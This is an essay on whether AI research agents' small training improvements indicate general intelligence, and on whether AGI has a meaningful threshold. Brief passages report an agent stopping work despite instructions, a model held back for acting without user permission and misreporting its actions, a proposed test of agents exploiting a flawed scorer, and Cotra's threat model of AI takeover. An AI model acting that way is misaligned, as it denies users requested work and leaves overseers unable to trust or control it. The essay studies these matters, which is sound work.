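In a search through hundreds of changes, this random variation can easily look like progress. Suppose that an agent tries 700 changes, none of which has any effect, and that the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. The best of the 700 will then look about 3.1 standard deviations better than it really is, a standard deviation being the typical size of an error. A single useless change has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking that good, but the agent tries 700 of them. About 16 of the useless changes would look at least two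 standard deviations better, which is close to the 20 that Karpathy's agent found.

The rule in autoresearch is stricter than this, because a change has to beat the best score so far, and each lucky result raises the bar. The first useless change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, the third has a 1 in 4 chance, and so on. For 700 changes these chances add up to about six:

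1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

If Karpathy's private version used the same rule, luck alone would have produced about six kept changes, far fewer than 20. Some of the 20 might still be useless. The real improvements will also tend to look larger than they are, because the rule is more likely to keep a change when its measurement was lucky.

Identical nanochat training runs can differ enough to change whether the model beats GPT-2. Before the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical code, and its CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the runs beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 and three fell short. Validation loss varies less between runs, so it is a better guide for an agent.

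Testing the agent's 20 changes on a 24-layer model is a useful check, because changes that had helped the 12-layer model only by chance would on average not help the larger one. The larger model's average CORE score rose from 0.2571 to 0.2690 over five runs, even though each run was shorter. The agent had chosen its changes by validation loss, not CORE, so this is fairly strong evidence of a real improvement.

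This is only a partial check. Karpathy transferred the changes as a bundle, so a few of them may have been useless. Both models also have the same basic design, and even the larger one is tiny. Two hours of training costs about $48, according to the estimate on nanochat's project page. A change that helps at both sizes might do nothing for a model that costs millions of times more. Karpathy suggests that the big laboratories repeat the check at each scale, with agents tuning small models and only the most promising ideas moving up to larger ones.

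### METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun that Karpathy's agent borrowed from has a longer record of progress, made mostly by people. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, until its validation loss reaches 3.28. They all use the same kind of eight-GPU machine, and the fastest time wins. The nonprofit METR studied the contest's history in April 2026.

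Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average gain per record was only about 4.6%, which compounds to roughly 31-fold over 77 records. Small improvements can therefore produce a very large one if they continue and build on each other. The average gain per record was still several times larger than the average gain from the changes Karpathy's agent found.

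With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a METR researcher graded the idea behind each record for depth:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | Adjusting a setting or adopting a ready-made library | Lowering a limit on the model's raw outputs from 30 to 15 |
| Moderate | Adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three stages |
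| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of an old one | Adding learned information about pairs of words at every layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new optimizer |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. These gains multiply, so the deep ideas and breakthroughs account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of the shallow records came from switching to a newly released library, which made training 30% faster. But these figures understate the value of deep ideas, because they measure only the effect on the speedrun. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger models, later adopted Muon.

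The contestants' ideas also became more original over time. The first 20 records mostly applied or adapted published techniques, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions, perhaps because contestants had already used most of the published techniques that helped.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each alongside a person. Hiverge changed how the GPUs share their work. Locus merged several steps in the calculation of the loss, and Aster made a GPU program use memory more efficiently. Station adjusted the training schedule and found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months. The METR researcher graded all four as shallow or moderate.

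METR doesn't conclude from this that agents have shallower ideas than people, because there are only four agent records and they look much like a random handful of recent human ones. The contest's history also leaves out the cost of the computing, how closely the human partners directed the work, and the failed attempts, so a quick success would look the same as one that followed thousands of failures. Some of the agents' ideas may also have come from text in their training data.

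### Agent records since April

Agents have set several more records since then. Two experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, provide much of the missing information about failures and cost. Both used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked for about two weeks in May. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. This 2% improvement came after roughly 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of GPU time. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart or correct an agent. Opus often declared the work finished and waited for instructions,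 despite being told to keep going.

The agents were good at combining methods and tuning them. But they relied heavily on ideas that human contestants were posting during the same weeks, and Opus found one important method only because people had restarted it. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting point.

In June the AI company Recursive used its own automated system to take the main speedrun record, which counts time. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) also claims the best results on two other benchmarks. According to a post by the researcher Yiping Wang on Backlist, the system cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or 3%. This improvement, like those of the four earlier agent records, is about the size of an ordinary human one.

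Prime Intellect's second experiment, in August, was much larger and cut the agents off from the internet. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, all starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human by then was 2,600. An agent had to train its recipe eight times and beat the target by a set margin on average, so the chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 was next at 2,920.

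The better models handled noise more carefully, measuring how much the scores varied and retesting borderline results. They also revisited rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that had hurt results individually but might help together, and one late test of this kind saved 31 steps. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of such a narrow task.

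Chance also affects the ranking of the models. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May it got down to 2,950 steps with access to the human contestants' work, but in August, without the internet, it only got down to 3,234. The August run lasted about a day and had less human help, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the May improvement depended on the contestants' ideas. In a separate test by Intology, the company behind Locus, agents with no internet and about 2.7 days of computing recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Fable 5's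 result is far better than this, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so these figures may already understate what agents can do.

### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest multiples come from an internal test at Anthropic in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

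These numbers can't be compared directly with Karpathy's 11%. A speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Karpathy's code was already fast. Anthropic's test also runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, so a good result may reflect general programming skill much more than any discovery about training.

Comparing the two dates is more informative, provided that Anthropic kept the task the same. A 3-fold speed-up is about 1.6 doublings and a 52-fold speed-up is about 5.7, so the later model achieved about three and a half times as many doublings. Because speed-ups multiply, the 17-fold difference between the scores doesn't mean that Claude became 17 times better at research. The improvement is large for 11 months, but Anthropic both built the test and reported the scores.

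## Are small improvements by research agents a sign of general intelligence?

When Karpathy's agent cut nanochat's training time by 11% in March 2026, some readers saw the result as a step towards AGI. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) was subtitled "AGI takes another small step forward". Natural 20, another newsletter, suggested that the project might be the first real step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Five months earlier, in an interview that Willison (2025) recommended, Karpathy had said that AGI was still a decade away.

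People who draw this inference rarely spell it out. In its simplest form it runs like this:

1. An agent improved a training script on its own.
2. Improving training scripts is what AI researchers do.
3. AI research takes general intelligence.
4. So the agent has general intelligence, or is close to having it.

The test on a larger model showed that the improvement was real. The argument's problems are in its other premises. Karpathy's remarks also suggested two different arguments for the same conclusion. One is that agents can pursue almost any measurable goal in this way, and the other is that AI has begun to improve AI.

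### Is the agent doing what researchers do?

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought small improvements by research agents were a sign of general intelligence. He wrote on Garry's List that Karpathy had turned one GPU into a research lab. Rhodes, a blogger who likes Karpathy's tool, thinks it is lazy to say that it "automated the researcher", and worries that engineers who rely on it will never learn to form a hypothesis worth testing.

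The best defence of Tan's view is that most AI research takes less inspiration than outsiders imagine. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this case in *Automating AI Research*. He describes the usual routine as taking a system that works, making it bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally, and the rest is "meat and potatoes" engineering.

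If Clark is right, the second premise is mostly true but the third is much weaker, because research that consists mainly of patient engineering may not require general intelligence. The inference works only if "research" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. Tuning a training script is research in a modest sense, but the research that seems to require general intelligence includes deciding what is worth studying.

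Critics say research agents make only small adjustments, and defenders reply that people do too. METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun supports the defenders, since most of the human progress there also came from shallow or moderate ideas. It would therefore be unfair to deny that an agent is doing research because its ideas are shallow. But this similarity to people doesn't show that the agent has general intelligence, because people also use theirs for tasks that don't require it, such as adding up a restaurant bill, which a calculator can do.

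### The AutoML objection

Other critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, or automated machine learning, in which a program runs many experiments to find good settings or network designs. Companies have used it for years. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, recalls in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AutoML drew immense hype during his doctorate but never changed his job.

Karpathy replied, in a comment Kahn quotes, that older searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison". They varied the design at random or by simple rules, whereas his agent is a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. He made a similar point on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the discussion under hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). He had briefly considered calling the project "autotune", but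 expected "autoresearch" to prove the better name.

One user there, janalsncm, accepted that the agent could in theory invent new techniques, but argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that uses past results to predict which settings to try next. Another user, who works at Nvidia, replied that Claude was trying ideas for him that no search over settings could reach, because each one meant rewriting core parts of the code.

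Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the objection directly. They gave nine search methods 24 hours each on Karpathy's task and ran each method three times. Some methods could only adjust 14 settings, such as the depth of the network and the size of each learning step. The code-editing agent could rewrite the training script, as in autoresearch. These are some of the average results, with lower scores better:

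| Method | What it could change | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy's starting point | | 0.991 |
| A mid-sized language model choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random guessing | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | The training script | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a Bayesian method from 2011 | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| A classical algorithm and Claude Opus 4.6 together | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

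Ferreira and colleagues say that the code-editing agent fell just short of the best classical method, TPE. The gap is about a tenth of the typical variation between repeat runs, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. Even a tie weakens the inference from small improvements to general intelligence, because TPE uses no knowledge of language models or any other subject. If it can produce a gain of this size, the gain isn't much evidence of intelligence in whatever produced it.

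The result only partly supports the critics. A person had to choose sensible ranges for the 14 settings before TPE could start, while Claude could work from the script alone. The combination, in which the algorithm proposed every experiment and Claude could revise about 30% of the proposals, also did better than either part alone. This suggests that Claude contributed some knowledge that the algorithm lacked. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an old model by now.

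Li (2026) offers evidence for Karpathy's view in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Two language models designed more than 10,000 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of network design explained 94% of the differences in performance, and the finer settings only 6%. Li concludes that the agents were discovering designs and not just tuning settings.

But this percentage shows which choices mattered for the task, and would be high even if the choices had been made at random. The agents were also picking components from a list that included six ready-made video-processing systems, one of which was far better than the rest. Fifty random picks would include that one about eight times. A comparison with random search is more useful. After 50 experiments, the agents scored 0.985 and random search scored 0.965. Even this is hard to interpret, because Li gives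 the best score as 0.9245 elsewhere in the paper. Li is also the sole author and was testing Li's own software.

Karpathy is right that an agent that can write any code differs in kind from a search over a fixed list, though his critics are right about most of what the agent found. Such an agent could stumble on or invent something remarkable, but inferring general intelligence requires evidence that it did.

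### Can an agent pursue any measurable goal?

Karpathy also wrote that an agent swarm could work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". This is a claim about breadth, which is what the "general" in AGI refers to. Lütke's experiment supports it, because the same kind of loop that tuned a language model also sped up software for web pages, and the two tasks have almost nothing in common.

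But many goals are not "reasonably efficient to evaluate". A school can measure exam results in a week, but it would have to wait years to find out whether its pupils still understood the subject. Lambert sees the same gap in AI, where people don't always find a model with a lower prediction error more useful. He thinks the best researchers balance many measures at once, and that improving a single one is a very different skill.

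A measure can also become unreliable when an agent optimises for it for long enough. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks. Agents can see one set of scores as they work, but they are graded on a hidden test to catch those whose visible scores rise only because they have fitted the quirks of the visible data.

In autoresearch, a person also chose the goal, the score and the limits. Tan sees this as good news for people, because the instruction file, not computing power, is now the bottleneck. It is also a reason to doubt that the agent's improvements show general intelligence, since someone had done much of the thinking before the agent started. One reply is that doctoral students often get their topics from a supervisor, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

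That is a fair reply, but a good student sometimes says that the question is the wrong one. Karpathy's agent can't change how it is scored, so we can't learn from a successful run whether it would have noticed a bad scoring method or known what to replace it with.

### Is this the start of self-improvement?

Karpathy called automated research "the final boss battle" and predicted that every leading lab would take it on. He admitted that these labs' code is far more complicated than his 630 lines, but thought the remaining work was "just engineering".

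Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent tuned a much smaller model, not itself. The language model running the loop was no better at research after two days than before. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a broader objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He agrees that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but says people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint. For example, programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, to build better compilers.

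Karpathy's prediction about the laboratories has held up well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying the same month that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Brin described people and models doing this work together.

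None of this requires the agents to have general intelligence. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not need them to build its own successor. He puts the chance that an AI could do so without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. On this view, a narrow system that is very good at AI engineering could help to produce AGI without being AGI itself. The self-improvement argument is therefore a reason to think that AGI may be near, rather than that it has arrived. Whether the improvements would build on each other quickly enough is a separate question.

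### How far the gains should change anyone's mind

A result is evidence for general intelligence only if it is more likely with general intelligence than without it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone initially gives a 10% chance that an agent has general intelligence. They think gains like Karpathy's are 90% likely if it does, and 80% likely if it is just a competent coding model in a search loop.

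Imagine 1,000 such agents. Of the 100 with general intelligence, 90 produce the gains. Of the 900 without it, 720 also do. The chance that an agent with the gains has general intelligence is therefore:

90 / (90 + 720) ≈ 11%

The result raises the probability of general intelligence by about one percentage point, because the gains were almost as likely without it (80%) as with it (90%). Someone who thinks the gains were only 50% likely without general intelligence would raise the probability to about 17%, but the tie with TPE makes the 50% estimate hard to defend.

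More results of the same kind don't add much evidence either. Ten independent ones would raise the 10% to about 27%, but they wouldn't really be independent. Once we know that a coding model can tune one training script, we should expect it to tune others, whether or not it has general intelligence.

Now suppose an agent does something that is 30% likely with general intelligence but 2% likely without it. Of the same 1,000 agents, 30 with general intelligence and 18 without it would succeed, so the probability that a successful agent has general intelligence would rise from 10% to about 63%. A rare achievement can therefore be much better evidence than a common one, even if most generally intelligent agents would fail at it.

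### More telling observations

One such achievement would be choosing a question that turns out to matter. A recent experiment came close to testing this. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that almost a thousand AI agents produced 936 studies between August and November 2026, reviewed one another's work and started a journal.

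People set the general directions, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and designed the experiments. The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations of existing tests. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers and scored the agents' work higher for rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). The gap in novelty is small, and AI judges may favour AI writing. Still, the pattern fits agents that work carefully but are poor at choosing what is worth studying.

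It would also be telling if an agent invented a method that other researchers adopted, as they adopted the Muon optimizer from the speedrun. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested for something like this in October. They asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one that people had developed and published in a paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covered only one technique, and an agent might do better on another.

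There are a few signs that agents at OpenAI are starting to contribute more than small improvements. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a company report from November in which researchers said where the main ideas for recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the initial training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights, and another said that his own idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with everything. These are a few employees' recollections, but they are relevant because they concern the source of the main ideas rather than small improvements.

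The November proofs are stronger evidence of general intelligence than any of the gains in training speed, because Claude's idea of using theta lifts surprised an expert. But people still set the agenda, as VentureBeat notes.

An agent could also show general intelligence by noticing that the score it has been told to improve measures the wrong thing. An evaluator could easily test this by hiding a flaw in the scoring program so that it rewards worse models, then seeing whether the agent exploits the flaw, misses it, or reports it and proposes a better measure. Agents do find some errors. Those in the three-month experiment found serious mistakes in papers that people had published, and the Station agent found a setting in the speedrun that had no effect. But finding such errors is easier than realising that a correctly calculated score measures the wrong thing.

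### Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested several of these abilities together. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for the conference.

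One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate funds for GPUs and full internet access.

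The agent did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. It also reviewed the literature and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. This surprised most of the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agent would get stuck on errors.

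The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but it had tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre". In the other paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

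The agent had plenty of time to do better. It planned 42 hours of exploration for the personas question and settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer read successive drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the criticisms that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but did not start over with a new approach. It also ignored the page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

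Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and it dropped its more marketable claims when the results went against them. They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons not to read much into the exact scores, but they don't explain the unspent money or the abandoned plans recorded in the logs.

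The rejections don't show that the agent lacks general intelligence either, since most well-educated adults couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, or even in six years. The study does weaken the second premise of the inference, because the agent could do everything autoresearch requires but couldn't do the rest of a researcher's job.

Newer models may do better. Claude Fable 5.2 showed some of the same habits when Mollick tested it in November, but he judged its entrepreneurship paper much more favourably than Africa and Nguyen judged Opus 4.8's work.

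## Is there a single threshold between today's AI and AGI?

Anyone who asks how likely an agent is to have general intelligence assumes that there is a line between systems that have it and systems that don't. Critics object that the line is too blurred to find, that AI systems differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them in a single order, and that nothing in particular would happen when a system crossed the line. People often combine these objections into the claim that "AGI is meaningless", but each could be true without the others. For example, the line could be badly blurred and crossing it could still matter enormously.

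### Is the boundary too blurred to find?

The complaint about vagueness is a version of an ancient Greek puzzle. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand could ever be a heap. The same reasoning about AI goes like this:

1. A chess computer isn't AGI.
2. Adding one small ability, such as filling in a tax form, never turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is.
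3. So however many abilities engineers add, the result will never be AGI.

This argument contains a mistake, because a system that could do everything people can do would be AGI on any ordinary definition. Philosophers still disagree about where the mistake lies. But the same argument would prove that there are no adults, since nobody becomes one in a single second, so it gives no special reason to doubt that AGI is possible.

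The puzzle does suggest that we may never be able to name the model with which AGI arrived. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the approach to AGI with driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Its boundary is blurred, but Los Angeles is clearly outside and San Francisco clearly inside. People argue more about the boundary as they get closer to it. A driver leaving Los Angeles has no reason to care whether the Bay Area includes the town of Gilroy, but might argue about it when driving through.

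On this view, the disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI suggests that it is near the boundary. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because people also disagree when they have money at stake or use different definitions. Even if GPT-6 Astra is close to AGI in ability, AGI may still be a long way off, because the last few missing abilities could be the hardest to build.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees AGI similarly but draws a different conclusion. In a 2026 essay, she calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term pointed in a useful direction when AI could only do single jobs, such as filtering spam. She argues that it no longer does, because today's best systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Toner and Irving can both be right, because a vague term can be useful from far away and too imprecise up close, as "the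 Bay Area" would be for someone driving from Los Angeles to a particular house.

People also often set sharp thresholds for gradual changes. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, although people mature over many years, and the rule works because anyone can check a date of birth. A similar rule for AGI would need something equally easy to check.

### Do jagged abilities have a single order?

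AI systems differ in many ways at once, whereas heaps of sand can differ only in their number of grains. Even exact measurement of AI systems therefore wouldn't settle where a single threshold for AGI lies.

Suppose that perfect tests exist for two hypothetical systems. Ledger is very good at professional work but learns little from experience. Pupil learns much better but knows less about any profession. The scores are out of 100, and a total of 65 counts as AGI:

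| | Ledger | Pupil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional work | 90 | 60 |
| Learning from experience | 30 | 70 |
| Total if professional work counts for 80% and learning for 20% | 78 | 62 |
| Total if professional work counts for 20% and learning for 80% | 42 | 68 |

Ledger qualifies as AGI and Pupil doesn't under the first set of weights, and the second set reverses the result. Pupil scores higher than Ledger when professional work counts for less than about 57% of the total. An employer might prefer the first set and a psychologist the second, and further testing of the two systems couldn't show which of them was right.

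The choice of definition matters because the abilities of real AI systems are so uneven that they may meet one definition of AGI many years before another. As Toner points out, people once expected AI to improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. If it had, a system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the choice would hardly have mattered.

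But the choice of weights affects which of two systems ranks higher only when each is ahead at something. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A system that matched people at everything would score 100% with any weights, so Hendrycks and colleagues' pass mark of 100% doesn't depend on the weights they chose, although every lower score does. The argument therefore rules out only a single threshold that lets a large lead in one ability make up for a shortfall in another.

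A threshold that requires every criterion to be met might be reached too late to be useful. Clerk, the hypothetical system with no lasting memory, would fall short of it however much it had already changed the economy.

### Would anything happen when a system crossed the line?

In "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that a declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to do anything differently. They consider this a bigger problem than finding the right definition. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which produced an explosion nobody could miss and helped to end a war almost at once. They expect AGI to have no such visible moment and no immediate effect.

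Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as mass unemployment, enormous growth or a loss of human control.
2. A more capable model is only an invention. It affects the economy after companies have built useful products from it and other people have changed how they work.
3. Those changes happen at the speed of people and institutions, and they took decades for electricity, computers and the internet.
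4. Catastrophic harm requires power, meaning the ability to change the world, as well as the ability to solve problems. People decide how much power an AI system gets.
5. So no level of ability produces the expected effects by itself, and a company's announcement that it has reached some level changes nothing.

An example from law on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the second step. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, add a further stage of adaptation. His software examples are a code editor built on a language model, then individuals using AI to make simple apps, and eventually extreme personalisation.

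The argument has some historical support. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. Medicine is a good current example. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat draws on the physician Emilia Javorsky's work to argue that a lack of intelligence isn't delaying cures for cancer. Most treatments that work in mice fail in people, and doctors need years to learn whether a treatment is working in a patient. A more intelligent AI might suggest better drugs, but it couldn't make patients respond to them sooner.

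The argument also counts against OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition describes the state of the world more than a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They say society shouldn't and won't, so no laboratory test of the AI alone could show that it does the researcher's job better. They conclude that people could identify AGI only after seeing its effects.

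#### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this view in 2026. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, lists "AGI is not a milestone" among the foundations of their thinking. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he added that their way of thinking about AI applies unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

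They are now more definite that the eventual change will be large. In the 2025 essay, they called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan calls AI transformative, perhaps on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, but expects the change to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call advanced AI "transformative" and expect human and organisational change to limit its pace more than the models' abilities will.

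#### Abilities that don't need slow adoption

The argument is weakest in assuming that every large effect has to wait for slow adoption, because some abilities work without anyone else's cooperation. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to retrain its staff. An army at war may adopt a new weapon much faster than law firms adopt new software, and the 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policies may be right but rejects their view of AI as merely a new tool. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

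AI research may be the most important exception. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. The industry is lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already trying to automate its own research. A laboratory that invents a better research agent can use it without first finding a customer. The precedent of electricity is much less reassuring when the inventor is also the first user, though this doesn't settle how much progress would speed up.

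The answer also affects how much a lead in AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and that a lead of months means little if adoption takes decades. They may be right about the use of AI in ordinary businesses, but a lead of a few months might grow if the leader's AI could quickly build much better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people control how much power AI has is also only partly reassuring. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user and didn't always report accurately what it had done. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have good reasons to withhold power from capable systems. But OpenAI acted because the model was exceeding what users had authorised,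 and that kind of control depends on someone noticing in time.

They concede that recursive self-improvement could be possible and could have some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for it. But they point out that a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. This is a good reply, and it allows for important thresholds other than AGI.

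### What could replace a single threshold?

Toner suggests that anyone who expects AI to change the world at some point should name the ability that would cause the change and explain why. She offers four possibilities. The first two columns below give her milestones and reasons, and the third gives the practical changes that would follow:

| Milestone | Why it might matter | What it would change |
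| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that fully automates AI research | It could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds much better AI | Safeguards would have to be ready beforehand, because there might be little time to add them later |
| AI that is as adaptable as people | It could cause huge and permanent job losses | Retraining would no longer be a dependable answer to unemployment |
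| AI that is self-sufficient | It would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could dispense with them | People would lose whatever protection they have from AI depending on them |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Its interests would count for their own sake | People would need to reconsider how they use, copy and delete AI systems |

These milestones call for different responses, and a system could reach some without the others. For example, an AI might be able to run a whole research laboratory without being conscious, or the reverse. If a government heard only that AGI had arrived, it wouldn't know whether to prepare for unemployment or to consider giving AI systems legal protection.

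Reaching the milestone of human-like adaptability would also weaken the case for gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to move to new tasks as AI takes over the old ones. This has worked before because machines needed years of further engineering to do the new tasks. If an AI could learn new work as quickly as people do, it could take over those tasks almost immediately.

#### A self-sufficient AI population

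Cotra describes self-sufficiency in more detail. She considers an AI population self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely with the machines it already controlled. It would have to maintain power stations and replace worn-out chips, which means operating robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch circuits into them and construct buildings for the finished computers. To keep growing, it would eventually also have to discover new science.

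This milestone avoids the problem of choosing weights, because lacking a single necessary ability is enough to fail. An AI population that could design superb chips but couldn't repair a power line would eventually shut down. Passing the milestone also has a clear consequence for Cotra's question of whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

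Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and how widely people have deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise OpenAI's definition for the same feature, but Cotra considers it an advantage. She expects companies to race to automate chip-making and the rest of the supply chain as soon as AI can do the work, and anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

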